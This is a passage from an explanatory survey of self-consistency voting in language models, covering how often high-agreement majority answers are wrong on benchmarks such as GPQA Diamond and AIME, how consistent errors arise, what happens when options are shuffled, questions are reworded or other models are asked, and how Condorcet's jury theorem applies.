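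Dividing the votes into groups of equal size avoids nearly empty bands, but it makes the limits of each band depend on the model. The top fifth might start at a share of 0.7 for a hesitant model, while a very consistent model might have too many unanimous votes to fit into one fifth. In the reanalysis, the top group for gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond contained 227 of 450 votes, all of them unanimous. With five or ten samples, it is simpler to give a row for every possible share, along with the number of questions in it, so that readers can group the rows themselves.

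### Fifty samples on hard questions

Ding analysed a much larger set of votes, collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. Each person ran one of three comparisons: gpt-4.1-nano against gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1-mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, or gpt-4.1-mini against gpt-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each vote consisted of 50 samples at temperature 1. The full set has 5,300 votes, or 265,000 samples, on 394 questions. On average, 2.5 people sampled the same question under the same condition.

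Ding compared agreement with accuracy in three comparisons, each with two conditions, on two benchmarks. For each of the twelve combinations, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the majority vote was correct. All twelve correlations were positive. They were lower on GPQA Diamond (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME (0.31 to 0.59), and gpt-4.1 had the lowest on both benchmarks.

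The table gives the results for GPQA Diamond. The ranges for gpt-4.1-mini cover the three groups of people who ran it without chain-of-thought prompting. The calibration error is the average gap between the agreement share and the observed accuracy.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority vote correct | Votes with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those votes | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
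| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.80–0.83 | 51–52% | 59–67% | 36–43% | 0.30–0.33 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

When gpt-4.1 had an agreement share of at least 0.8, its majority vote was wrong 48% of the time (interval 40% to 56%). Its error rate over all votes was 52%, so discarding the 23% of votes below that threshold would have reduced the error rate by only four points. Agreement was more useful for gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompting, where the same threshold cut the error rate from 42% to 28%.

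Requiring stronger agreement improves accuracy somewhat. In the reanalysis in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, gpt-4.1's unanimous votes on GPQA Diamond were right 59% of the time (interval 52% to 65%). Unanimous votes from gpt-4.1-mini were right 74% of the time, or 83% with chain-of-thought prompting. On AIME, the fifth of gpt-4.1's votes with the highest agreement were right 42% of the time, compared with 12% for a single sample. These high-agreement answers were more than three times as likely to be right as a random sample, but most of them were still wrong.

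The AUROC values in the reanalysis differ between the benchmarks in the same way, ranging from 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME. The GPQA values are close to the 0.656 that Arana and colleagues found for the easier multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Agreement ranked answers about equally well on GPQA and MMLU, even though a unanimous vote was far more likely to be right on one than the other.

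Ding's data don't include which version of each model the participants used or when they ran it, and OpenAI can update a model without changing its name. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with dated versions of gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, using 20 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. The average agreement shares were again 0.89 and 0.82, and both models were right on 48% of the questions, so an unrecorded update probably doesn't explain gpt-4.1's overconfidence. The repeat was too small to confirm that agreement also ranks gpt-4.1's answers less well.

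The participants also wrote their own prompts, and this may matter more. The reanalysis paired votes that different participants had collected from gpt-4.1-mini on the same GPQA question. The leading answers differed in 40% of the 178 pairs. Even among pairs where one vote had an agreement share of at least 0.98, they differed in 17%. Differences between prompts, parsers or model versions probably caused this, because a second set of 50 samples from the same answer distribution would almost never overturn a vote of 49 to 1. Ding's table therefore averages over many prompts, and a user with one fixed prompt could get quite different numbers.

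Ding also notes that participants may have shared code, so their results may not be fully independent. Ding adds that a few GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. Wrong keys would make high-agreement answers look less accurate than they are.

### Models released in 2026

Few studies report accuracy by agreement level for models released in 2026, and those that do are small. Ding sampled ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions from Claude models. When the agreement share was at least 0.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time. Opus reached that level of agreement on 88% of the questions, so its error rate is based on about 42 questions and has an interval of 23% to 51%. Across all 48 questions, the majority vote was right 58% of the time for Opus and 63% for Sonnet. Ding couldn't control the temperature, and these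 models reason before they answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for gpt-4.1.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* sampled five newer open-weight models the same way, with 32 samples per vote at temperature 0.7. It doesn't report accuracy by level of agreement, but its figures imply the average share of samples that agreed on the winning answer when that answer was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, this share was about 0.93 for Gemma 4 31B and about 0.58 for Qwen3.8-27B, although their single-sample accuracies were similar, at 47% and 42%. Flagging votes with agreement below 0.8 would probably catch most of the Qwen model's errors and miss most of the Gemma model's.

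Agreement levels can also indicate accuracy outside text. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that majority votes on audio questions were right about 67% of the time at high agreement, 43% at medium and 32% at low.

### Why the results differ

The largest contrast is between the unanimous votes in the two main studies. They were wrong 9.5% of the time for Arana and colleagues, and 41% of the time for gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The difficulty of the questions can account for much of this. In the data from Arana and colleagues, 91% of the correct majority votes were unanimous, and so were 40% of the wrong ones. Suppose those two percentages stayed the same, but the majority vote was right on only 48% of questions, as it was for gpt-4.1. The error rate among unanimous votes would then be

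(0.52 × 0.40) / (0.52 × 0.40 + 0.48 × 0.91) ≈ 0.32.

Harder questions alone would raise the error rate from 9.5% to about 32%, even if agreement separated right from wrong answers just as well. A table from an easy benchmark therefore overstates accuracy on hard questions. This calculation is rough because harder questions would probably also change how often right and wrong votes are unanimous.

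The number of samples can't explain the gap. Fifty matching samples are a stricter test than five, which often match even when the model is somewhat undecided. If Ding's participants had drawn only five samples, the unanimous band would have included more questions on which the model was undecided, and it would probably have been even less accurate.

Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration either. Oh and Lee measured the calibration of vote shares for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ten samples per question. The calibration error was 0.044 on trivia questions, 0.076 on the MATH benchmark and 0.137 on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The model's majority vote was right on 52.5% of the MATH questions. That is almost the same accuracy as gpt-4.1-mini had on GPQA Diamond, but gpt-4.1-mini's calibration error there was at least 0.30. When accuracy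 was low, the Llama model's agreement was also low, but gpt-4.1-mini's often wasn't.

One likely reason is the format of the answers. MATH problems have open answers, so mistakes can lead to many different results. In a four-option question, wrong samples can only fall on three options, and they often fall on the same one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this idea into a condition for trusting a majority. Suppose the most common wrong answer to a question never accounts for more than 1/L of the total probability of wrong answers. Since that total can't exceed 1, no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so any answer that does must be right. If the errors are divided evenly between two wrong answers, L is 2 and any answer with a probability above 0.5 is right. If they all fall on one wrong answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees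 that the majority is right.

The condition is hard to use in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban tested it on questions about charts, redrawing each chart in eight styles to get several answers to each question. Among the questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. That corresponds to a safe share of 0.67 to 0.75, but half of these questions had more concentrated errors and would need a higher limit. L can only be measured on questions with known answers, and the condition applies to the true share, which small samples tend to overstate.

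Agreement can be poorly calibrated even when questions are open-ended. On AIME, where the answer can be any of 1,000 numbers, gpt-4.1 had a calibration error of 0.30, because its average agreement share was 0.46 but its majority vote was right only 17% of the time. Calibration also depends on the model, since Gemma and Qwen differed on the same questions. Published studies usually differ in question set, model, prompt and number of samples at the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each affects calibration.

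The same vote split can correspond to different accuracy, even on similar material. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) produced five answers to each GSM8K problem by adding random noise inside the model during its reasoning, rather than by ordinary sampling. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, 4-1 votes were right on 84% of 160 problems, and votes with only two matching answers were right on 50% of 50 problems. In the mixed set that Arana and colleagues used, a 4-1 vote was right only about 45% of the time.

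### Tests of the consistency hypothesis

All of these methods assume that right answers tend to resemble a model's other answers more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, call this the consistency hypothesis and tested three versions of it:

- **Sim-correct:** a correct response is more similar to the other correct responses than an incorrect response is.
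- **Sim-separate:** correct responses are more similar to each other than incorrect responses are to each other.
- **Sim-any:** a correct response is more similar to all the other responses than an incorrect response is.

Only sim-any can be used without an answer key, because the other two require knowing which responses are correct.

Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translating questions into SQL, a language for searching databases. They generated 30 responses per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. In most experiments, they measured the similarity of two responses by dividing the number of distinct words found in both by the number found in either. They then split each dataset into random groups of questions and used a t-test in each group to check whether the average similarity was higher for correct responses.

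The average difference was in the predicted direction for all three versions on all eight datasets, and it was largest for sim-correct. The results were less clear for small groups. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, sim-any passed the test in 60% of groups of about five questions, and in a lower percentage of smaller groups. The hypothesis therefore has good support for collections of questions, but much less for individual questions.

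The tests probably overstate the evidence for the hypothesis. A t-test assumes independent measurements, but each response appears in 29 comparisons with the others. Combining questions can also make correct responses look more similar on average even if they aren't within each question, because easy questions contribute many similar correct responses and hard ones many scattered wrong responses. Mixing temperatures may have a similar effect, since responses at high temperatures are likely to be both more varied and more often wrong. The difference in similarity between correct and wrong responses was larger with several temperatures than at a fixed 0.25.

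The similarity scores were still useful for ranking responses. Xiao and colleagues scored each response by its average similarity to the others. The best form of average reached an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA (questions about short passages), 0.80 on trivia questions and 0.76 on SQL, while the average probability of a response's tokens reached 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 respectively. These figures are for individual responses, so they can't be compared directly with those for majority votes.

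On two of the SQL datasets, the difference predicted by the hypothesis was smaller for a DeepSeek model trained on similar examples than for a Code Llama model that only saw a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the wrong answers less varied. If so, training a model for a task could improve its accuracy while making its remaining errors harder to detect from disagreement.

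## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer B to a question 99% of the time and the right answer 1% of the time. Ten samples will all be B about 90% of the time, and if the right answer appears, it will probably have one vote against nine. More samples only make B more certain to win the vote, because they come from the same answer distribution.

A wrong answer can also win with a smaller lead, as in the 6-3-1 vote when the runner-up is right. Voting then does worse than a single sample. Bahuguna found that on 57% of GPQA Diamond questions, a vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B was less likely to be right than a single sample. With a split vote, the user can at least see that the leading answer has a competitor, which they can't when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

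### Errors that recur in every sample

To define consistent errors, Tan and colleagues took a model's greedy answer to each question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more responses at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. They compared meanings with the two-way implication test from semantic entropy. The definition depends on the number of samples, since an answer that the model gives only 82% of the time would still appear in all 15 about one time in 20.

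Semantic entropy, calculated from ten samples, was much better at separating right answers from inconsistent errors than from consistent ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for consistent ones, slightly worse than chance (0.5). Across four models and two datasets, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones.

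The low figures largely follow from the definition. If the samples for every error are unanimous, no right answer can have more agreement than an error. Suppose 92% of the right answers are also unanimous. These tie with the errors and count as half, the other 8% have less agreement and count as zero, and the AUROC is 0.46. The few values above 0.5 presumably occur because the ten samples can disagree where the earlier fifteen did not. The result therefore mainly confirms that a count of agreement contains no useful information about these errors, and adds little to what is known about semantic entropy.

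The tests of other methods are more informative, because the definition of a consistent error doesn't guarantee that they fail. For the same model and dataset, the average probability of the response's tokens had an AUROC of 0.82 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on consistent ones. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.76 and 0.63. The best method that used only the original model scored 0.92 and 0.79. It was a probe, a small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's internal activations. The model's internal state can contain some evidence of an error even when every sample agrees, but extracting it requires labelled examples and access to its activations.

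Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. They made fewer mistakes overall, but a greater share were consistent errors, which resampling can't expose. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

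### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Another possible cause is the long written reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model's weights. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one wouldn't test this properly, because the two usually differ in training too. The experiment used the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, with eight samples per question at temperature 0.6. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems with open answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

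The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. It is the match rate from the 6-3-1 vote, calculated on the wrong samples alone. If n samples are wrong, and n₁ of them give one wrong answer, n₂ another and so on, the index is

[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

When three of eight samples are right, the outcome of the vote depends on how the five wrong ones are split. If they split 2-2-1 among different answers, two of their ten possible pairs match, so the index is 0.2, and the right answer wins with three votes. If they split 4-1, six of the ten pairs match, so the index is 0.6, and a wrong answer wins by four votes to three.

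The table shows the average index with reasoning off and on, and the percentage of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Fewer than half right, off | Fewer than half right, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 12% | 3% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
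| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 79% | 14% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 39% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 19% | 11% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. If reasoning had no effect, all ten would rise in about one in 1,000 experiments. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the ten comparisons involve only two sets of weights, both tested on the same questions. The individual differences are also imprecise, and four of the ten 95% intervals include zero.

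Differences in accuracy could distort this comparison, because the index is defined only for questions with at least two wrong samples, and reasoning made the models much more accurate. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 117 such questions with reasoning off and only 25 with it on. Those 25 were probably harder, and harder questions might produce more uniform mistakes in either mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions where both modes produced at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons, AMC with the 32B model, was excluded because it had only seven such questions. The index still rose in all of the other nine, with a median increase of 0.12, so a difference in question difficulty is much less likely to have caused the result.

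Reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers the 8B model gave across MATH-500, from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence that reasoning concentrates errors, since a model that is right more often will give fewer distinct answers even if its errors are just as scattered. The multiple-choice results don't have this weakness, because the model chose among the same four or ten options in both modes and its errors still became more concentrated.

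To see whether the pattern holds outside Qwen3, Althoubi predicted in advance that reasoning models would have an index above 0.45 on MATH-500 and that other models would be below it. All eight models tested, including ones from the Olmo and Gemma families, matched the prediction. On the two multiple-choice sets, the groups overlapped because Gemma-3-27B had a higher index than some reasoning models.

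With reasoning turned on, a model's wrong answers are more likely to agree, which should make voting less effective. But how the wrong answers are distributed affects voting mostly on questions where fewer than half of the samples are right, and reasoning cut the share of those questions from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the ten comparisons. A user who turns reasoning on therefore gets fewer wrong majorities.

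Althoubi looked for direct harm from voting on questions where at least one sample was right but fewer than half were. The majority vote was right on 9.8% of these for the four reasoning models and 14.4% for the other four. The reasoning models did worse, as expected, but the difference could be due to chance because accurate models leave so few such questions to study.

Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. Across the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model. The difference disappeared when Althoubi compared the four reasoning models with the other four, so it may be specific to Qwen3.

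### Why small voting gains can mislead

In Althoubi's data, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy on MATH-500 by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had less room to improve, since a model that is right 96% of the time can gain at most four points. Their smaller gain therefore doesn't by itself show that voting works less well for them.

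A fairer comparison divides the gain by the largest gain possible, giving (a₈ − a₁)/(1 − a₁), where a₁ is the accuracy with one sample and a₈ the accuracy with eight. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B improved from 84.4% to 89.4%, which is 32% of the possible gain (5.0 of 15.6 points). With reasoning on, it improved from 94.8% to 96.4%, which is 31% (1.6 of 5.2 points). The average gain was a quarter of what was possible for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the other four benchmarks, it was 16% for reasoning models and 9% for non-reasoning models. Althoubi reported the threefold difference as a finding in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it after making this correction.

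The same correction changes the interpretation of *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested models on the American law school entrance exam. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5's first sample was right 97.3% of the time, and a vote over five samples 99.0%. The study calls the effect negligible and reports that the model typically gave the same wrong answer in all five samples on the questions it missed. Yet only about 28 of the first samples were wrong, and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. The repeated errors can therefore account for only the ten or so that remained. Voting helped Claude Opus 4 less, correcting 13 wrong answers but making four right ones wrong.

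The raw gain of 1.7 points may still be the right figure for deciding whether to pay for five samples. But it is misleading as a guide to what kind of errors a model makes, because a small gain can mean either that the errors are consistent or that there were few to correct.

### How much a fixed preference explains

When a wrong answer wins by a large margin, the simplest explanation is that the model has a fixed preference for it, meaning that it gives that answer with the same high probability every time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* tests how much of the agreement on wrong answers this can explain. The procedure works as follows:

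1. Set aside one vote in which the leading answer was wrong.
2. Use the other votes on the same question to estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each of the wrong ones.
3. Simulate new votes of the same size by drawing every sample independently with those probabilities.
4. Keep the simulated votes in which a wrong answer leads, and calculate their average agreement share.
5. Repeat this for every wrong vote, and divide the average simulated share by the average real one.

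A ratio of 1 means that a fixed preference reproduces all the agreement. If the real wrong votes had an average agreement share of 0.8 and the simulated ones 0.6, the ratio would be 0.75, and a quarter of the agreement would need another explanation. Setting each vote aside when estimating the preference keeps that vote from partly predicting itself.

| Data | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family, votes from Ding's 53 participants | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
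| Five open-weight models, one fixed procedure | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

For the GPT-4.1 models, a fixed preference reproduced most of the wrong agreement on GPQA Diamond and less on AIME. For the Qwen and Gemma models, it reproduced all of the wrong agreement on both benchmarks. Some values are slightly above 1 because the preferences were estimated from only three other votes per question, which makes the simulated votes agree a little too much. The explanation requires a preference for particular wrong answers. When the simulation for the GPT-4.1 models spread wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement.

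The data can't fully separate the possible causes of the difference between the model families. All the GPT-4.1 votes came from participants who wrote their own prompts, while all the open-weight votes came from one fixed procedure. Training, capability and the number of samples per vote also differ. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-122B was right in 22% of its AIME samples, within the GPT-4.1 range of 12% to 38%, and still had a ratio of 1.04.

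The sampling procedure is probably the main cause. With one prompt and one set of weights, the software draws each response independently from a single answer distribution, so the ratio should be about 1. With a different prompt for each participant, the preferred answer can change from one vote to the next, and when it does, other participants' votes predict it poorly. For gpt-4.1-mini on AIME, two participants' votes had different leading answers in 82% of 175 pairs, about twice the rate on GPQA Diamond. The ratio was also lowest on AIME.

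The study tested this idea by letting the preference vary between simulated votes. It estimated the amount of variation from half of the questions and applied it to the other half. On AIME, the simulated votes agreed 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as the real ones, so variation between votes is more than large enough to account for the gap. Settling the matter would require sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly with one fixed prompt.

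The method measures how strongly a model favors a wrong answer, but it doesn't identify the cause. A misconception in the training data, a misleading phrase in the question or a bias toward option C could each produce the same ratio.

### Shuffling the answer options

Repeating the same prompt can't expose an error the model makes consistently, so a check has to change something. On a multiple-choice question, the easiest change is to reorder the options. If the model then chooses the same letter, even though that letter now labels a different answer, the option's position influenced its choice. If it chooses the same answer under a new letter, position doesn't explain the choice, but the answer may still be wrong.

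Ding tested the effect of answer order on 48 GPQA Diamond questions, 12 for each correct letter. gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1 each answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. A user could not have detected this from the first vote alone. Both models also chose D too rarely, about 15% or 16% of the time compared with the expected 25%, regardless of which answer was listed there.

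Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. These figures are less certain, because the intervals for each model overlap. A bias against the letter D can't easily explain the fall, because the correct answers were originally spread evenly over the four letters and random shuffling should keep them roughly even. With only 48 questions, part of the fall may be due to chance.

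### Rewording the question

Rewording the question tests whether an error depends on a particular phrase. If the model gives a different answer to a faithful rewording, we can tell without an answer key that at least one of the two answers is wrong. If the answer stays the same, it may be correct, or the model may be making an error that doesn't depend on the phrasing.

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) applied this and similar checks to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 800 financial questions, 600 from multiple-choice professional exams and 200 from FinQA, a set of calculations based on financial tables. They changed the questions in up to ten ways, including rewording, reordering the options, translation and adding true background information. Each type of change had three variants, so each comparison covered four answers, including the one to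 the original question.

Their consistency score is 1 if all four answers match and, on multiple-choice questions, about 0.59 if three match. They counted a score of at least 0.8 as high, so a multiple-choice question scored high only if all four answers matched. The model's answer was wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 comparisons, and 1,213 (60%) of those wrong answers had high consistency, so the changes exposed only about 40% of the errors.

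Consistency still helped identify wrong answers. The answer was wrong in 5.8% of the high-consistency comparisons, which made up 90% of the total, and in 34% of the rest. Keeping only the high-consistency comparisons would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the high-consistency errors were identical across all the variants, and treat this as evidence of a stable preference for one wrong answer. The figure probably reflects the mix of question types instead. It corresponds to 942 errors, exactly the number of high-consistency errors on the three multiple-choice exams. An error on those exams counted as high-consistency only if every variant got the same answer, so all 942 had to be identical. The other 271 errors came from FinQA, where the scoring apparently never counted two numerical answers as identical. The 60% figure doesn't have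 this problem.

Rewording the question exposed no more of the consistent errors than a much milder change did. GPT 5.5 gave a wrong answer with high consistency in 5.3% of the rewording comparisons and Claude Opus 4.5 in 6.4%. When Zhang and colleagues varied only the reasoning instructions, the figures were 4.9% and 5.0%, and when they reordered the options, 4.4% and 5.3%. Most of these errors evidently didn't depend on the question's wording or the order of its options. The percentages are less precise than the large number of comparisons suggests, because the same 800 questions appear many times, and a few that the models consistently get wrong could account for a large share of the errors.

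Ding's main data happen to allow a version of this check, because different participants wrote different prompts for the same questions. Ding called a vote confidently wrong if its agreement share was at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples were right. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, 50% of the questions had at least one confidently wrong vote, and 28% had a confidently wrong vote from every participant. For gpt-4.1-mini, the share of questions with a confidently wrong vote from every participant was 11% to 15% without chain-of-thought prompting and 8% with it.

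The 28% probably overstates how often errors survived a change of prompt, because some questions had only one participant. The counts in the later reanalysis imply that up to 29 of the 182 questions had only one vote, and that vote was wrong. Without them, the figure could be as low as 12%. Some errors did recur, though. On two questions whose correct answer was B, every participant who sampled them got a unanimous vote for C, even with different models.

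### Asking a different model family

A model from another developer has different weights and partly different training data, so it may not consistently give the same wrong answer as the first model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. They also used a second model to improve their probe. They gave it the first model's answer, trained another probe on its internal activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for the consistent errors of Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. A larger second model from a different family worked best.

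Ding's results are less encouraging. On 46 GPQA Diamond questions, Ding compared the majority answers of gpt-4.1 with those of three Claude models. If both models were wrong, they often chose the same wrong option:

| Compared with gpt-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
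| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for how often each model chose each wrong letter, so a shared preference for certain positions doesn't explain the matches. The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Agreement shares on these matching errors averaged about 0.85 for gpt-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models, so the votes were not close. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one of the six, every model chose D although the answer key lists B, which could be due to a common misconception or to one of the wrong answer keys that Ding suspects in GPQA.

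The two studies seem to conflict partly because they use different denominators. Tan and colleagues divide by all of the first model's consistent errors, even where the second model was right, while Ding divides only by the questions both models got wrong. But gpt-4.1 got roughly half of the 46 questions wrong, so its ten matches with Haiku would still be around 40% of all its errors, far more than 9.6%. One likely reason for the remaining difference is the answer format, since Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, while each GPQA question has only three wrong options.

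In the financial study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave a wrong answer with high consistency in 159 of 4,264 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues calculate that independent errors would produce about 45 such cases. Some of the excess arises because the same questions are hard for both models, while the calculation treats every question as equally difficult. Shared difficulty still matters to a user, because it makes a second model least reliable on the questions where the first one most needs checking.

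Adding still more models has diminishing returns. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of language models that judge other models' work. In their main panel of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of r provide as much evidence as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. For ten judges this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the figure they report. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies.

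## Why another sample matters mainly when the vote is split

If a model gives the same answer almost every time, another sample will probably repeat it and leave the winning answer unchanged, even if it is wrong. More samples can change the result when the samples are split between answers. The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, where a short calculation gives the exact effect of voting.

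### Voting with two possible answers

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is right if at least three of them are. All five are right with probability p⁵. Exactly four are right with probability 5p⁴(1 − p), because any one of the five can be the wrong one. Exactly three are right with probability 10p³(1 − p)², because there are ten ways to choose the three. The vote is therefore right with probability

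p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

The table compares this with a single sample, and adds the same calculation for 25 votes.

| One sample | Five votes | Change | 25 votes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.009 | −0.091 | 0.000 | −0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.058 | −0.142 | 0.000 | −0.200 |
| 0.40 | 0.317 | −0.083 | 0.154 | −0.246 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.683 | +0.083 | 0.846 | +0.246 |
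| 0.80 | 0.942 | +0.142 | 1.000 | +0.200 |
| 0.90 | 0.991 | +0.091 | 1.000 | +0.100 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | +0.010 | 1.000 | +0.010 |

When each sample has a 0.5 chance of being correct, voting doesn't change accuracy, because both answers are equally likely to win. When that chance is near 1, voting adds almost nothing because few errors are left to correct, which also limited the gains of Althoubi's reasoning models. Below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy by as much as it raises it at the same distance above 0.5, since an odd number of votes between two answers can't tie.

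With five votes, the gain is largest when p is about 0.76, where accuracy rises by 0.147 and the slope of the formula, 30p²(1 − p)², equals 1. With 25 votes, the largest gain is 0.29, at a p of about 0.67. A larger vote can reveal a smaller majority, so it helps most on questions closer to an even split.

The effect of a few extra samples is even more concentrated in split votes. Suppose a user has drawn five samples and draws two more. The winner can change only if the first five split 3-2 and both new samples go to the answer that was behind. After a 4-1 vote, two more samples can at most narrow the lead to 4-3.

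| One sample right | First five split 3-2 | Wrong winner becomes right | Right winner becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 58% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.60 | 58% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

At 0.95, the two extra samples almost never change the winner. At 0.4 and 0.6, they change it 14% of the time, by turning a 3-2 vote into a 3-4 vote. The change is more often an improvement at 0.6 and a mistake at 0.4, but the user can't tell from the votes which case applies.

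### Condorcet's jury theorem

The first table illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem. If independent voters choose between two answers, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If that probability is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply the theorem to asking several models one question, or one model the same question several times. They show that disagreement is normal even when voting works well. With 20 independent voters who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two voters disagree with it in 61% of votes. A few dissenting samples are therefore no reason to distrust a large majority.

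A majority is weaker evidence for its answer when the vote is close. If 14 voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but Sasahara and colleagues calculate that it is right only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8-6.

That calculation depends on knowing that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on the question being asked. Suppose instead that a model's samples are right 70% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. The leading answer would then be right exactly half the time, whether the vote was 8-6 or 14-0, because the two kinds of question together produce any given split equally often with the right answer ahead and with it behind.

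A good average score doesn't guarantee that the theorem's condition holds either, because a model that is right 70% of the time across a test can still be right less than half the time on many of the questions.

### More than two answers

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. It only has to be more common than each of its rivals. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.35, and consider two ways of dividing the other 0.65:

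| Wrong answers | One sample | Five votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 0.10 and one at 0.05 | 35% | 52% | nearly 100% |
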